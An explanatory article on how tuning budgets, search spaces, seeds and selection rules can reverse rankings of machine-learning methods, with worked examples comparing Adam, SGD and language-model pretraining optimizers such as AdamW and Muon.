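# How tuning and compute budgets affect which machine-learning method appears to win

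## How two training methods are compared

Machine learning means fitting a model to data instead of writing its rules by hand. Researchers often propose new methods for doing this, and they usually argue for a new method by comparing it with an existing one, called the baseline. They train models with both methods, score them on the same task, and report which method scored better. Other researchers then build on the method that won.

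Before a method can produce a score, someone has to choose its hyperparameters and a seed. Hyperparameters are settings that are fixed before training instead of learned from the data, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the model. The seed is the number that determines the random choices in a run, such as the model's starting values and the order of the training examples. Changing the hyperparameters or the seed changes the score, sometimes by more than the gap between the two methods.

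A method's published lead may come from the method itself or from how carefully it was tuned. Teja S, Mai and colleagues (2020), in *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning*, cite several studies in which a reported advance turned out to come from better tuning. A ranking reversal occurs when a change in the comparison procedure, rather than in the methods, changes which of two methods scores higher.

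In *Show Your Work*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019) compared two classifiers at sorting sentences into five grades, from very negative to very positive. One was logistic regression, a simple method that adds up weighted word counts. The other was a convolutional neural network (CNN), which runs learned filters over short stretches of text.

### Choosing the search space

The search space is the list of hyperparameters that may vary, with a range and a distribution for each. For the CNN, Dodge and colleagues varied the learning rate from 0.000001 to 0.1, the number of filters from 64 to 512, and dropout (the share of units switched off at random during training) from 0 to 0.5. Logistic regression had a different list, which included the strength of the penalty on large weights and the method of counting words.

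These ranges already bias the comparison. The CNN's best learning rate was 0.0008. Dodge and colleagues drew learning rates on a logarithmic scale, which gives each power of ten an equal share of the draws, so a fifth of them fell between 0.0001 and 0.001. On a linear scale, fewer than one draw in a hundred would have fallen there, and the CNN would have looked much worse for the same tuning effort.

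Researchers' experience with a method also biases the comparison. People who have used a method for years know roughly where its good settings lie and can search a narrow range around them, while newcomers waste trials on poor settings. Teja S and colleagues therefore count the search distribution as part of the method, and they want whoever proposes a method to publish one with it. They also object to ranges that researchers pick by hand for each dataset, because picking them involves a little tuning before the official tuning starts.

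Checking whether good settings cluster near the edges of a search range can reveal that the range is too narrow, since better settings may lie outside it. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) trained control policies from recorded data on 114 datasets. They calculated the share of trials with at least one hyperparameter within 5 percent of a boundary, and compared the best tenth of trials with all trials. The share was higher among the best trials by a median of only 0.1 percentage points across nine algorithms, which suggests that the ranges were generally wide enough, though the difference reached 4.8 points for one algorithm.

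### Running the trials

A trial is one training run with one setting, made in order to choose a setting. The number of trials, or the compute they use, is the tuning budget. Three search methods are common:

- Grid search takes a few values for each hyperparameter and tries every combination, so the number of trials multiplies with each hyperparameter added.
- Random search draws each setting independently from the search space. Bergstra and Bengio (2012), in *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, showed why it tends to win when only a few hyperparameters matter: with two hyperparameters, nine grid trials test three values of the important one, and nine random trials test nine.
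- Bayesian optimization fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to pick the next setting, for instance the one with the greatest expected improvement over the current best, the rule that Snoek, Larochelle and Adams (2012), in *Practical Bayesian Optimization of Machine Learning Algorithms*, favored.

Many researchers also just adjust settings by hand, which Dodge and colleagues call the least reproducible option, because different people make different decisions.

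Dodge and colleagues gave each classifier 50 random trials. The best validation accuracy was 40.5 percent for the CNN and 39.8 percent for logistic regression. With fewer than about ten trials each, however, logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy. Researchers with different budgets could therefore run the same experiment honestly and publish opposite rankings.

A comparison is harder to interpret when the two methods have different budgets. If the method with the smaller budget wins, the result stands, since more tuning could only have helped it. If the method with the larger budget wins, readers can't tell whether the method or the extra budget made the difference. A new method is likely to have the larger budget in the paper that proposes it, because its developers have spent months on it and perhaps an afternoon on the baseline. *Best Practices For Empirical Meta-Algorithmic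 Research* (2025), a set of guidelines from the COSEAL research network, calls for giving the baseline the same tuning attention as the new method. "The same" could mean an equal number of trials or equal compute time, which are very different budgets when a CNN trial took 39 seconds and a logistic regression trial took under two.

Ritzert (2026), in *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, collected results from 885 peer-reviewed papers on graph learning, which deals with networks of linked items. In 67.1 percent of the papers he analyzed, at least one result was significantly worse than a value that another paper had already reported for the same method on the same dataset. This figure calls for caution because a language model extracted the results, some of them may come from incompatible evaluation setups, and a paper with many results is more likely to include at least one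 weak one. The share of individual results that fell short was lower, at most 29.6 percent on any dataset. Weak baselines are still common by this measure, and many were very weak. In 38.5 percent of cases, substituting the better published value closed at least half of the method's distance to the best known score.

Papers rarely include enough detail for readers to check how the methods were tuned. Dodge and colleagues randomly sampled fifty experimental papers from a 2018 language-processing conference. Of these, 74 percent reported at least some of the best-performing hyperparameter values, 10 percent reported the number of search trials, and 8 percent reported the search bounds.

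### The expected best score

If a ranking depends on the budget, the obvious remedy is to report the score at every budget. Dodge and colleagues supplied a formula for doing so. Suppose the trials are independent draws, as in random search. The best of n trials is at most v only if all n of them are at most v, which happens with probability P(score ≤ v)^n. Subtracting the probability that all n fall strictly below v leaves the probability that the best is exactly v. Weighting each possible score by that probability gives the average:

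E[max of n] = sum over scores v of v × (P(score ≤ v)^n − P(score < v)^n)

In an invented example, method A scores 70 whatever its settings, while method B has a one-in-ten chance of scoring 80 in each trial and otherwise scores 60. The chance that n trials of B all miss the good setting is 0.9^n, so B's expected best score is 80 − 20 × 0.9^n.

| Trials per method | A, expected best | B, expected best |
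|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 62.0 |
| 3 | 70 | 65.4 |
| 6 | 70 | 69.4 |
| 7 | 70 | 70.4 |
| 20 | 70 | 77.6 |
| 50 | 70 | 79.9 |

A leads with a budget of up to six trials, and B leads with seven or more. Each ranking is correct for its own budget. Teja S and colleagues draw the same contrast between a method with good settings in a narrow range, which wins with a large budget, and a method with decent settings across a wide range, which wins with a small one.

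B's score of 69.4 is an average over searches that each end at either 80 or 60. With six trials, the chance of ending at 80 is about 47 percent, so a single six-trial experiment ranks B first almost as often as A. Even with twenty trials, about one search in eight misses the good setting and puts A ahead.

Researchers don't know the probabilities, so they estimate them from the trials they have already run. This is appealing largely because it requires no extra training. However, the formula does not apply to Bayesian optimization, where each trial depends on earlier ones, and Dodge and colleagues make no claim about budgets beyond the number of trials run.

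The estimate is also slightly too low on average. Suppose three trials scored 60, 70 and 80, and we want the expected best of two. The formula treats the three scores as the whole distribution and allows the same trial to be drawn twice, which gives 74.4. Averaging the best score over the three pairs of different trials gives 76.7, and this second estimate is unbiased. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021) compared the two estimates in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*. They ran 100 trials for each of two text classifiers, then repeatedly drew samples of 15 to 30 trials and counted how often each estimate ranked the wrong classifier higher. The unbiased estimate did so more often, because it varies more from sample to sample. When the budget equals the number of trials run, the unbiased estimate is the highest score observed, which is the number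 most papers report.

*Show Your Work with Confidence* (Lourie, Cho and He, 2023) shows how far small samples can mislead. It compares two kinds of neural network on a news-classification task using tuning curves, which plot the best score so far against the number of trials. Two samples of 25 trials, drawn from the same pool, led to opposite conclusions about whether one network ever overtook the other, and the curves gave no sign that they were unreliable. The paper proposes adding a confidence band that contains the whole true curve with a stated probability. With 48 trials per model, the bands were narrow enough to give strong evidence that the language model DeBERTaV3 beats its predecessor, DeBERTa, at every budget examined.

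Finding good settings can also take a different number of trials than ranking algorithms reliably. Omi and colleagues ran about 200 trials for most pairs of algorithm and dataset, then checked how many of those trials were needed to reach similar results. On tasks with continuous controls, such as moving a robot's joints, most of the improvement in scores came within 25 to 50 trials, but the ranking of algorithms took longer to stabilize. A flat tuning curve therefore doesn't prove that the ranking is stable. On Atari games, where the actions are discrete, the ranking stabilized within 10 to 25 trials, while scores kept rising slowly.

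### Selecting by validation score

For each method, the researcher then keeps the setting that scored highest on the validation set, which is data reserved for such choices. The researcher has to specify which score to use, on which data, and at which checkpoint (a saved stage of a training run). A selection rule that favors one method can by itself determine which method wins. For example, always using the last checkpoint puts a method that peaks early at a disadvantage.

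Validation scores are also noisy. The sentiment task has 1,101 validation sentences, so an accuracy near 40 percent has a sampling error of about 1.5 points. Part of that error cancels when two classifiers are evaluated on the same sentences, but the CNN's 0.7-point lead is still weak evidence that it is better.

The trial with the highest validation score usually has both a good setting and favorable noise, so its score overstates how well it will do on new data. This overstatement tends to grow with the number of trials, so comparing validation scores gives the more heavily tuned method a small unfair advantage.

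Sometimes a setting gets the best validation score mostly by luck. In *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025) reanalyzed the tuning records of seven earlier studies, considering only searches that had found at least one real improvement on the starting setting. In about 60 percent of these searches, choosing settings by validation score did no harm. In about 10 percent, the search ended on a setting that did worse on new data than the first one tried. The problem was concentrated in the records of some studies and almost absent from others, and Schneider and colleagues are concerned about it mainly where data are scarce. It is a reason to keep the default settings among the candidates as a check.

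### Rerunning with new seeds

The next step is to train each method several more times at its chosen setting, changing only the seed. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) likens this to measuring one object twice to learn how precise the ruler is. The spread across seeds shows how much results vary when nothing of interest changes, and a difference between methods has to be large compared with that spread.

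The arithmetic is short. Let s be the standard deviation of scores across seeds. The average of n runs has a standard error of s/√n. When one such average is subtracted from another, the squared errors add, so the standard error of the difference is

s × √(2/n)

if both methods have the same s and the same number of independent runs. As a rough guide, a gap smaller than twice this figure is weak evidence of a real difference.

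In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) repeated the whole pipeline 30 times for each of eight models on each of five benchmarks. They used fresh data splits, settings and seeds each time, so s, the standard deviation across runs, includes variation from all three. On a paraphrase-detection task, two neighboring models differed by 0.30 points, with an s of about 1.34. The standard error of the difference is 0.35, larger than the gap, so 30 runs per model are not enough to rank them. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, two other models differed by only 0.25 points, but s was about 0.24. The standard error there is 0.06, so the ranking is reliable. With three runs per model, the standard error would have been 0.20, and the same gap would have been weak evidence of a difference. The number of seeds a study needs therefore depends on both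 the gap and s.

Language models are often scored by their loss, a measure of prediction error. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) gives an s of 0.0082 for a model with 300 million parameters, estimated from five runs. At that s, two methods with five runs each would need to differ by about 0.01 in loss before the difference deserved much attention.

Some papers repeat only the evaluation without retraining the model, which misses most of the noise. In *The FID Lottery* (2026), a study of image generators, retraining with the same recipe changed the quality score 3.2 times as much as drawing new images from one trained model. Changing the seed can also reverse the result of a comparison. *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer* (2026) compares two rules for choosing settings, using five matched seeds. In 10 of the 12 tasks where the rules chose different settings, which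 rule did better changed from one seed to another.

In *We need to talk about random seeds*, Bethard (2022) treats the seed as one more hyperparameter and divides its uses into safe and risky. He considers it safe to try several seeds and keep the best by validation score, to combine models from different seeds into an ensemble, or to measure how sensitive a method is to its seed. He considers it risky to use one fixed seed for everything, because this underestimates what a method can do and does not guarantee identical results on some hardware. Although the points above make rerunning with new seeds look like good practice, he also considers it risky to compare two methods by varying only the seed. Of the 85 language-processing papers he read, 24 made the first risky use and 24 made the second.

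His reason is that a method is a family of models, one for each setting, and seeds at one setting sample only a small part of that family. Omi and colleagues' data support this. In 92 percent of their pairs of algorithm and dataset, scores varied more across settings than across seeds. Extra seeds also can't make up for a search that missed the good settings. Among the best quarter of settings, however, the two kinds of variation were about equal, so seed noise is no longer minor once a method is adequately tuned.

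Bethard offers two remedies. A researcher comparing whole model families should vary all the hyperparameters together, including the seed. One comparing the best model from each family should tune the seed as well, then resample the test examples to check how reliable the gap between them is. The second remedy shows only that one trained model beats another. That is enough for a leaderboard, but it leaves out the variation between training runs. Someone choosing a method for future use will train a new model, so repeated training runs with well-chosen hyperparameters are still better evidence for that choice.

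### Reporting on the test set

The last step is to score the chosen models on the test set, which should have played no part in any earlier choice. Researchers don't always follow this textbook rule. Fregonara and colleagues point out that the official example code for PyTorch, a widely used software library, keeps whichever checkpoint does best on the same data that researchers commonly use for the final score.

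Researchers trained 36,000 models to measure how rankings change when settings are chosen on test data instead of validation data. When only one model had its settings chosen on the test set, it moved up the ranking in 18 of the 40 combinations of model and benchmark. When every model did, only 2 of the 40 changed rank, each time in a swap between neighbors too close to tell apart. In both cases, choosing settings on the test set raised scores, by 0.1 to 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and by as much as 2.8 on a small language task.

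Unequal treatment damaged the rankings, much as unequal tuning budgets do. The result covers random search with 30 trials per run. A researcher who repeatedly adjusts settings by hand after checking the test score could fit the test set more closely, but Fregonara and colleagues did not test how much more.

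## Adam against SGD: rankings that follow the search space

An optimizer is the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters (the numbers it learns) during training. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is one of the simplest, and Adam, which Kingma and Ba introduced in *Adam* (2014), is one of the most popular. Researchers comparing the two have reached opposite conclusions, sometimes with the same network and images, and much of the disagreement comes from which hyperparameters they tuned.

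### The update rules

At each training step, the software computes a gradient from a small random batch of examples. The gradient gives the slope of the loss with respect to every parameter, so a small move against it should lower the loss. Write θₜ for the parameters after step t and gₜ for the gradient at that step. SGD moves each parameter in proportion to its gradient:

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − η gₜ

Plain SGD has one hyperparameter, the learning rate η. In practice researchers also lower η during training, and the schedule adds a few more choices.

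SGD with momentum (momentum for short) moves along a running sum of past gradients:

uₜ = γ uₜ₋₁ + gₜ

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − η uₜ

The coefficient γ controls how slowly old gradients fade. If the gradient stays constant, u grows toward g/(1 − γ), so the steps approach ten times the size of SGD's at γ = 0.9 and a hundred times at γ = 0.99. The best learning rate therefore depends on γ.

Adam keeps one running average of the gradients and another of their squares:

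mₜ = β₁ mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁) gₜ

vₜ = β₂ vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂) gₜ²

Both averages start at zero, which makes them too small at first. Adam corrects this by computing m̂ₜ = mₜ/(1 − β₁ᵗ) and v̂ₜ = vₜ/(1 − β₂ᵗ), and then updates each parameter separately:

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − α m̂ₜ / (√v̂ₜ + ε)

The hyperparameters β₁ and β₂ set how quickly older gradients lose weight in the two averages, and α is the learning rate. Multiplying all the gradients by ten multiplies both m̂ and √v̂ by ten, so the step hardly changes. The step size is usually at most α. Kingma and Ba argued that this makes a good α easy to guess, and wrote that Adam's hyperparameters typically need little tuning. Their defaults are α = 0.001, β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 and ε = 10⁻⁸.

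The last hyperparameter, ε, prevents division by zero and also controls how much Adam evens out the steps. Suppose one parameter has a steady gradient of 0.1 and another has one of 10. With the defaults, both move by 0.001 per step. With ε = 1,000 and α = 10, the first moves by 0.001 and the second by 0.099. Those steps are almost proportional to the gradients, and SGD with a learning rate of 0.01 would take nearly the same ones.

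### The case against adaptive optimizers

Adam, like the older AdaGrad and RMSProp, is an adaptive optimizer, which scales each parameter's step according to the size of that parameter's past gradients. *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* (Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues, 2017) compared these three with SGD and momentum on four tasks: classifying the CIFAR-10 images, predicting the next character of *War and Peace*, and parsing English sentences with two different parsers. It concluded that models trained with adaptive optimizers generalize worse, meaning that they do worse on new data, even when they fit the training data equally well or better.

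The evidence was clearest on CIFAR-10, where SGD reached a test error of 7.65 percent and RMSProp, the best adaptive optimizer, reached 9.60 percent. Standard deviations over five runs were below 0.2 points, so seed noise can't explain the gap. The differences elsewhere were smaller. RMSProp came close to SGD on *War and Peace*, and on one parser SGD's best score was 91.24 against Adam's 91.11. Adam reached its best score in 6 passes through the data, and SGD needed 18 to match that score.

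Wilson and colleagues also constructed an artificial dataset on which the adaptive optimizers fail and SGD succeeds. The first feature of each example is its label (1 or −1), the next two always equal 1, and each remaining feature appears in only one training example. When most training labels are positive, the adaptive optimizers give the first three features equal weight. A new example shares only those three with the training data, so its score is a positive constant times their sum, which is 3 or 1 depending on the label. The model therefore classifies every new example as positive. SGD finds a solution that makes no errors. The dataset is extreme by design, but it proves that two optimizers can fit the same training data perfectly and still make very different predictions on new examples.

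Wilson and colleagues tuned the learning rate carefully. For each optimizer, they tried at least five initial rates, extended the grid whenever the best value fell at its edge, and tuned how the rate decayed. The best initial rate on CIFAR-10 was 0.5 for SGD and 0.0003 for Adam. They left everything else at default values because they had found that the learning rate and its decay mattered most. The defaults constrained Adam but not plain SGD, because Adam also has β₁, β₂ and ε, while plain SGD has no other optimizer hyperparameters to tune. Because CIFAR-10 had no separate validation set, they chose the settings for it by lowest training loss, which is an odd criterion for a study of generalization.

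Their conclusion still shapes practical advice. *Gradient Descent Algorithm Survey* (2025) recommends SGD, optionally with momentum, as the baseline when the goal is the best test performance.

### How Adam can imitate momentum

In *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning*, Choi, Shallue and colleagues (2019) challenged this conclusion with a mathematical argument and rerun experiments. The argument uses what they call an inclusion relationship. Optimizer A includes optimizer B if, for any settings of B, A can be set so that its updates come as close as desired to B's, at every step and for any history of gradients. Momentum includes SGD, since setting γ = 0 gives SGD exactly.

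Adam includes momentum. To imitate momentum with learning rate η and coefficient γ, set β₁ = γ and β₂ = 0, and let Adam's learning rate follow the schedule αₜ = ε η (1 − γᵗ)/(1 − γ). (The schedule printed in Choi and colleagues' appendix omits the division by 1 − γ, but the next line of their derivation uses it.) Then:

1. With β₁ = γ, Adam's average is momentum's running sum times a constant: mₜ = (1 − γ) uₜ.
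2. The correction for starting at zero gives m̂ₜ = (1 − γ) uₜ/(1 − γᵗ). Multiplying by αₜ cancels both factors and leaves ε η uₜ.
3. With β₂ = 0, Adam remembers only the latest squared gradient, so √v̂ₜ = |gₜ| and the denominator is |gₜ| + ε.
4. Dividing top and bottom by ε turns the step into η uₜ/(1 + |gₜ|/ε).
5. As ε grows, |gₜ|/ε shrinks toward zero and the step becomes η uₜ, which is momentum's.

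Setting β₂ to zero only keeps the algebra short. Any β₂ will do once ε is much larger than √v̂ₜ.

A perfectly tuned Adam therefore can't do worse than a perfectly tuned momentum on whatever measure the tuning targets. If an experiment ranks Adam lower, the search missed or excluded Adam's best settings. Wilson and colleagues' proof about the artificial dataset is an exception to this argument only because it leaves out ε. With a large enough ε, Adam would approximately follow momentum to the solution that makes no errors.

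The argument doesn't guarantee that anyone will find the right settings, which may lie many orders of magnitude from the defaults. α and ε also have to change together. When ε is large, the size of Adam's steps scales with the ratio α/ε, so raising ε to a million while leaving α at 0.001 gives steps about a billionth the size of the gradient, and the model barely learns. A researcher who added ε to the search but kept α in its usual range would wrongly conclude that large values of ε are useless. Choi and colleagues avoided this by searching over ε and α/ε instead of ε and α.

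They also propose defining an optimizer more strictly, as an update rule together with the list of hyperparameters that the user may vary. Under this definition, Adam with ε fixed at 10⁻⁸ and Adam with a tuned ε are different optimizers, and Wilson and colleagues tested only the first.

### Rerunning the comparisons

Choi and colleagues first reran the CIFAR-10 experiment, which trained a VGG-16 network, using Wilson and colleagues' released code. Tuning only the learning rate, over the original grid, they reproduced the original result, in which Adam and RMSProp did worse than SGD and momentum. When they also tuned γ for momentum and ε for Adam and RMSProp, all four optimizers reached nearly identical test error. This took 24 trials per optimizer to find a promising range and 16 more within it.

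The final search range for Adam's ε was 10⁶ to 10¹⁰. These values are far larger than any plausible gradient, so the version of Adam that caught up was effectively momentum. The rerun shows that Adam's deficit depended on the restricted search, but it isn't evidence that Adam's step scaling works well on this task.

In another rerun, Choi and colleagues used their own code, kept ε and the other optimizer hyperparameters at Wilson and colleagues' values, and tuned only the learning rate and its schedule, using a linear decay. The optimizers' results again matched within the error bars, so ordinary Adam could do as well as SGD on this network, given a suitable schedule. Wilson and colleagues had reported that no step-decay scheme stopped the adaptive optimizers from stalling.

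The other comparison that Choi and colleagues reran came from *DeepOBS* (2019), in which Schneider, Balles and Hennig described a benchmark package. For the baseline results, Schneider and colleagues tuned only the learning rate, trying 36 values between 0.00001 and 100 and choosing the one with the best test accuracy. They kept momentum's γ at 0.99 and Adam's other hyperparameters at their defaults. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, momentum scored 60.33 percent, SGD 57.06 percent and Adam 56.15 percent. Choi and colleagues also found Adam behind momentum when they tuned only the learning rate. When they tuned all the optimizer hyperparameters and the schedule, Adam came first, momentum second and SGD third. They got the same order on *War and Peace*, which was also a ranking reversal because Schneider and colleagues had found SGD ahead there.

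Optimizers can still differ after thorough tuning, however. Choi and colleagues ran their full protocol on four further tasks and never found an optimizer doing worse, beyond the error bars, than one it includes as a special case. The choice of optimizer hardly mattered for an image classifier on CIFAR-10, but it mattered a great deal for a Transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, trained on a billion-word text collection called LM1B. There, Adam reached the target error in 60 percent of the steps momentum needed, and matched SGD's final result in 25 percent of SGD's steps. Momentum had been tuned too, so a lack of tuning probably doesn't explain why it was slower.

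Across those four tasks, the best values of ε for the adaptive optimizers spanned ten orders of magnitude, so no single default can suit them all. On ImageNet, a large image collection, NAdam, a variant of Adam, reached 77.1 percent accuracy with ε = 9,475. The best published figure for momentum with comparable image processing was 76.5 percent. Choi and colleagues want studies that fix ε at 10⁻⁸ to justify that choice. They did not vary the batch size, which other work had found to affect the gaps between optimizers.

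### When users have few trials

Most people who train a model can't search twenty orders of magnitude for ε. Choi and colleagues chose their ranges separately for each task, starting with guesses informed by years of experience and refining them through preliminary experiments. They acknowledge that this effort is hard to quantify. They noticed afterwards that fewer than 20 trials would often have given similar results, but those trials would have used ranges they had already narrowed, which someone facing a new task doesn't have.

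Teja S and colleagues designed their benchmark for this user. Because they count the search distribution as part of the optimizer, each optimizer had to use one distribution for all nine of their tasks. They ran a wide random search on the tasks, kept the settings that came within 20 percent of the best result, and fitted a distribution to them. They then calculated the expected best score at each budget with Dodge and colleagues' formula. Their method removes the hand-picked ranges, but it fits the distributions largely to the same tasks it later uses to test the optimizers, and it doesn't count the initial search toward the optimizers' budgets.

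Adam with only its learning rate tuned was the most reliable choice. At every budget, it was more likely than fully tuned Adam or the leading versions of SGD to give the best result on a task drawn at random from the nine. The SGD versions scored about 20 percent below it with few trials and about 10 percent below with many. Fully tuned Adam started lower but came within 2 or 3 percent of it with more trials. For both Adam and SGD, tuning fewer hyperparameters gave better average results on the classification tasks up to about 16 trials. Measuring the budget in computation instead of trials did not change these conclusions.

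This result contradicts Wilson and colleagues, who found that Adam needed as much tuning as SGD. It is compatible with the inclusion argument, because that argument concerns the best settings that exist, while Teja S and colleagues measured how quickly a search finds good ones. Teja S and colleagues object that Choi and colleagues in effect compared optimizers with an unlimited tuning budget.

The two studies disagree about particular tasks. On CIFAR-100 and *War and Peace*, Choi and colleagues ranked a fully tuned Adam first, while Teja S and colleagues found that versions of SGD became the better choice at large budgets. This may be partly because Teja S and colleagues drew Adam's learning rate and ε independently and kept ε at or below 1, so their search would seldom have found a large ε together with the large learning rate it needs. Even when the same general procedure is used to set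 every optimizer's search space, it can leave out settings that one of them depends on.

Schmidt, Schneider and Hennig (2021), in *Descending through a Crowded Valley*, widened the comparison to fifteen optimizers on eight tasks. They tested each optimizer with four learning-rate schedules and four tuning budgets: a single run at default settings, or 25, 50 or 75 trials of random search. They tuned with one seed, then repeated each best setting with ten seeds. The benchmark took more than 50,000 training runs.

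No optimizer was best on all eight tasks, and the rankings shifted with the budget and the schedule. Newer methods did not consistently beat Adam. Its defaults worked well on several tasks, while the defaults for SGD and momentum did badly. Tuning for 50 trials improved on the defaults by a median of about 3.4 percent, but some combinations of optimizer and task did not improve. Trying several optimizers at their default settings worked about as well as tuning one of them. On six of the eight tasks, the better of untuned Adam and untuned AdaBound, a variant of Adam, generally scored within the range of the tuned optimizers.

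This is useful advice for a user with little computing time, but the study is more limited as a comparison of the optimizers. Schmidt and colleagues tuned Adam's α, β₁ and β₂ but not ε, so their Adam could not imitate momentum. They also did not test Transformers or ImageNet, and they warn that trying several defaults might work less well on those tasks. Choi and colleagues had found their large gap between Adam and momentum on a Transformer.

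### Stopping bad runs early

Random search trains every setting to the end, whereas most people would stop a run if the loss exploded in the first minute and try something else. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *How Much Progress Have We Made in Neural Network Training?*, therefore argue that benchmarks using random search exaggerate how long it takes to tune a sensitive optimizer. Bad settings that fail quickly waste little of a user's time. An optimizer whose settings all give similar, mediocre results could take longer to tune in practice, because the user has to train with each setting for a while to tell them apart.

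The protocol uses a search method called Hyperband, which tries many random settings in short runs, keeps the best third, runs those three times as long, and repeats until a few settings have had a full run. It then starts again with fewer settings and longer first runs, because early results can be misleading.

Xiong and colleagues tested whether this resembles human behavior by asking people to find the best of ten learning rates for SGD on CIFAR-10, letting them pause or stop runs. The participants' average progress followed Hyperband's more closely than random search's. However, the study is small, and choosing among ten learning rates that span nine orders of magnitude is easy because most of the bad values are obviously bad. It therefore provides little evidence about how people tune four interacting hyperparameters.

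Xiong and colleagues then compared seven optimizers, first tuning only the learning rate and then every hyperparameter. Their main score averages the best result found so far over the whole search, with more weight on the early part. The figures for SGD and Adam were:

| Task | SGD, learning rate only | Adam, learning rate only | SGD, all tuned | Adam, all tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images | 88.87 | 90.42 | 90.20 | 89.27 |
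| CIFAR-100 images | 66.85 | 65.88 | 67.36 | 67.57 |
| CelebA faces (lower is better) | 0.1430 | 0.1356 | 0.1407 | 0.1389 |
| MRPC sentence pairs | 69.90 | 84.90 | 71.53 | 85.23 |
| PPI protein network | 76.77 | 95.08 | 94.64 | 92.62 |
| Walker2d simulated robot | 2795 | 3822 | 2978 | 4080 |

SGD and Adam swap ranks on three of the six tasks: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the protein network. On the protein network, SGD trailed Adam when Xiong and colleagues tuned only the learning rate and left SGD's momentum at its default of zero. Tuning momentum as well raised SGD's score by almost 18 points and put it ahead.

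The swaps also depend on how the benchmark scores a search. If only the best result at the end counts, SGD and Adam change places only on CIFAR-10, and SGD's lead on the protein network disappears. A score that favors early progress suits a user who needs a decent model soon. The final result matters more to a company that retrains the same model every week, because it can reuse the settings from one long search in many runs.

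Fully tuned Adam also peaked lower on CIFAR-10 (92.58 percent) than Adam with only its learning rate tuned (93.65 percent). Hyperband had a limited budget, and the extra hyperparameters made good settings harder to find. With perfect tuning, the larger search space would have done at least as well, because it contains every setting in the smaller one.

On MRPC, which involves fine-tuning a pretrained language model to recognize paraphrases, the choice of search space made little difference. Under both ways of scoring the search, Adam led SGD by 13 to 16 points whether Xiong and colleagues tuned one hyperparameter or all of them.

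## Optimizers for language-model pretraining: speedups against a tuned AdamW

Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a language model. The model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, from a very large collection of text. Most developers train with AdamW, a variant of the Adam optimizer. Researchers have proposed many replacements, often reporting that they train a model 1.4 to 2 times as fast. Most of these gains shrank when other researchers tuned AdamW properly. Researchers now disagree about whether the remaining gains fade as models grow, or only seem to fade because the new optimizers are badly tuned at larger sizes.

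### What a twofold speedup means

A twofold speedup usually means the new optimizer needs half as many training tokens as AdamW to reach the same loss. If AdamW reaches a loss of 3.0 after 20 billion tokens and the new optimizer reaches it after 10 billion, the speedup is 2.

Researchers can afford to train AdamW at only a few token budgets, so they fit a curve to the results and estimate the rest. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, used this curve for each model size:

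L(D) = a D⁻ᵇ + c

Here D is the number of training tokens, and a, b and c are fitted constants. Solving for D gives the number of tokens AdamW would need to match a rival optimizer's final loss. The rival's speedup is that number divided by the number of tokens the rival used.

Loss falls slowly as training gets longer, so a small difference in loss converts into a large speedup. In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out that at the low end of published estimates, a 2 percent change in loss corresponds to a 40 percent change in compute. An optimizer can therefore appear much faster than AdamW just because the AdamW baseline was slightly mistuned.

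Comparing optimizers by token count also leaves out how long each step takes. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) compares AdamW with a newer optimizer, Muon, on image generators with 1.3 to 15 billion parameters. Muon had the lower loss after the same number of steps, but AdamW reached the same intermediate losses in less wall-clock time.

### AdamW, Muon and their relatives

AdamW adds weight decay to Adam's update:

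θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − α m̂ₜ / (√v̂ₜ + ε) − α λ θₜ₋₁

The last term shrinks every weight by the fraction αλ at each step, where λ is the weight-decay coefficient. AdamW applies this shrinkage without dividing it by √v̂. If the loss instead included a penalty on large weights, Adam would divide the penalty's gradient by √v̂ too, so weights with large gradients would hardly shrink.

AdamW is a scalar optimizer, meaning that it scales each parameter's update separately. But most of a Transformer's parameters are entries in matrices, and matrix-based optimizers such as Muon take this structure into account.

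Suppose the gradient for a two-by-two weight matrix has rows (3, 2) and (2, 3). This matrix stretches the input direction (1, 1) by a factor of 5 and (1, −1) by a factor of 1. These factors are its singular values. Adam's first step divides each entry by its own size, which leaves a matrix of four ones. That matrix stretches (1, 1) by 2 and sends (1, −1) to zero, so the weaker direction gets no update. Muon sets both singular values to 1, which gives the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the two directions get equal updates.

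In practice, Muon does this to a running sum of gradients and approximates the result with a few rounds of matrix multiplication, because exact singular values are slow to compute. It updates only the matrices inside the Transformer's layers, and AdamW usually updates the other parameters. SOAP, Shampoo and Kron are also matrix-based. SOAP rotates the gradient so that its rows and columns are roughly uncorrelated, applies Adam, and rotates the result back. Lion is a scalar optimizer that saves memory by using only the sign of a running average.

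### Tuning every optimizer

Wen and colleagues tested eleven optimizers, including AdamW, on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. Most runs used one to eight times the Chinchilla ratio of about 20 training tokens per parameter, which a 2022 study estimated to be the best use of a fixed compute budget.

A full search at every size would have cost too much, so they tuned in three phases:

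1. In six of the cheaper settings, they tuned by coordinate descent. They varied one hyperparameter over a grid while holding the others fixed, kept a new value if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated until nothing helped. For AdamW this covered eight hyperparameters, including batch size.
2. They looked for hyperparameters that needed a different value in different settings. If some single value came within 0.0064 of the best loss in all six, they stopped tuning that hyperparameter. In six more settings they retuned only the others. AdamW had four of these (learning rate, warmup, weight decay and batch size), while Muon had only the learning rate.
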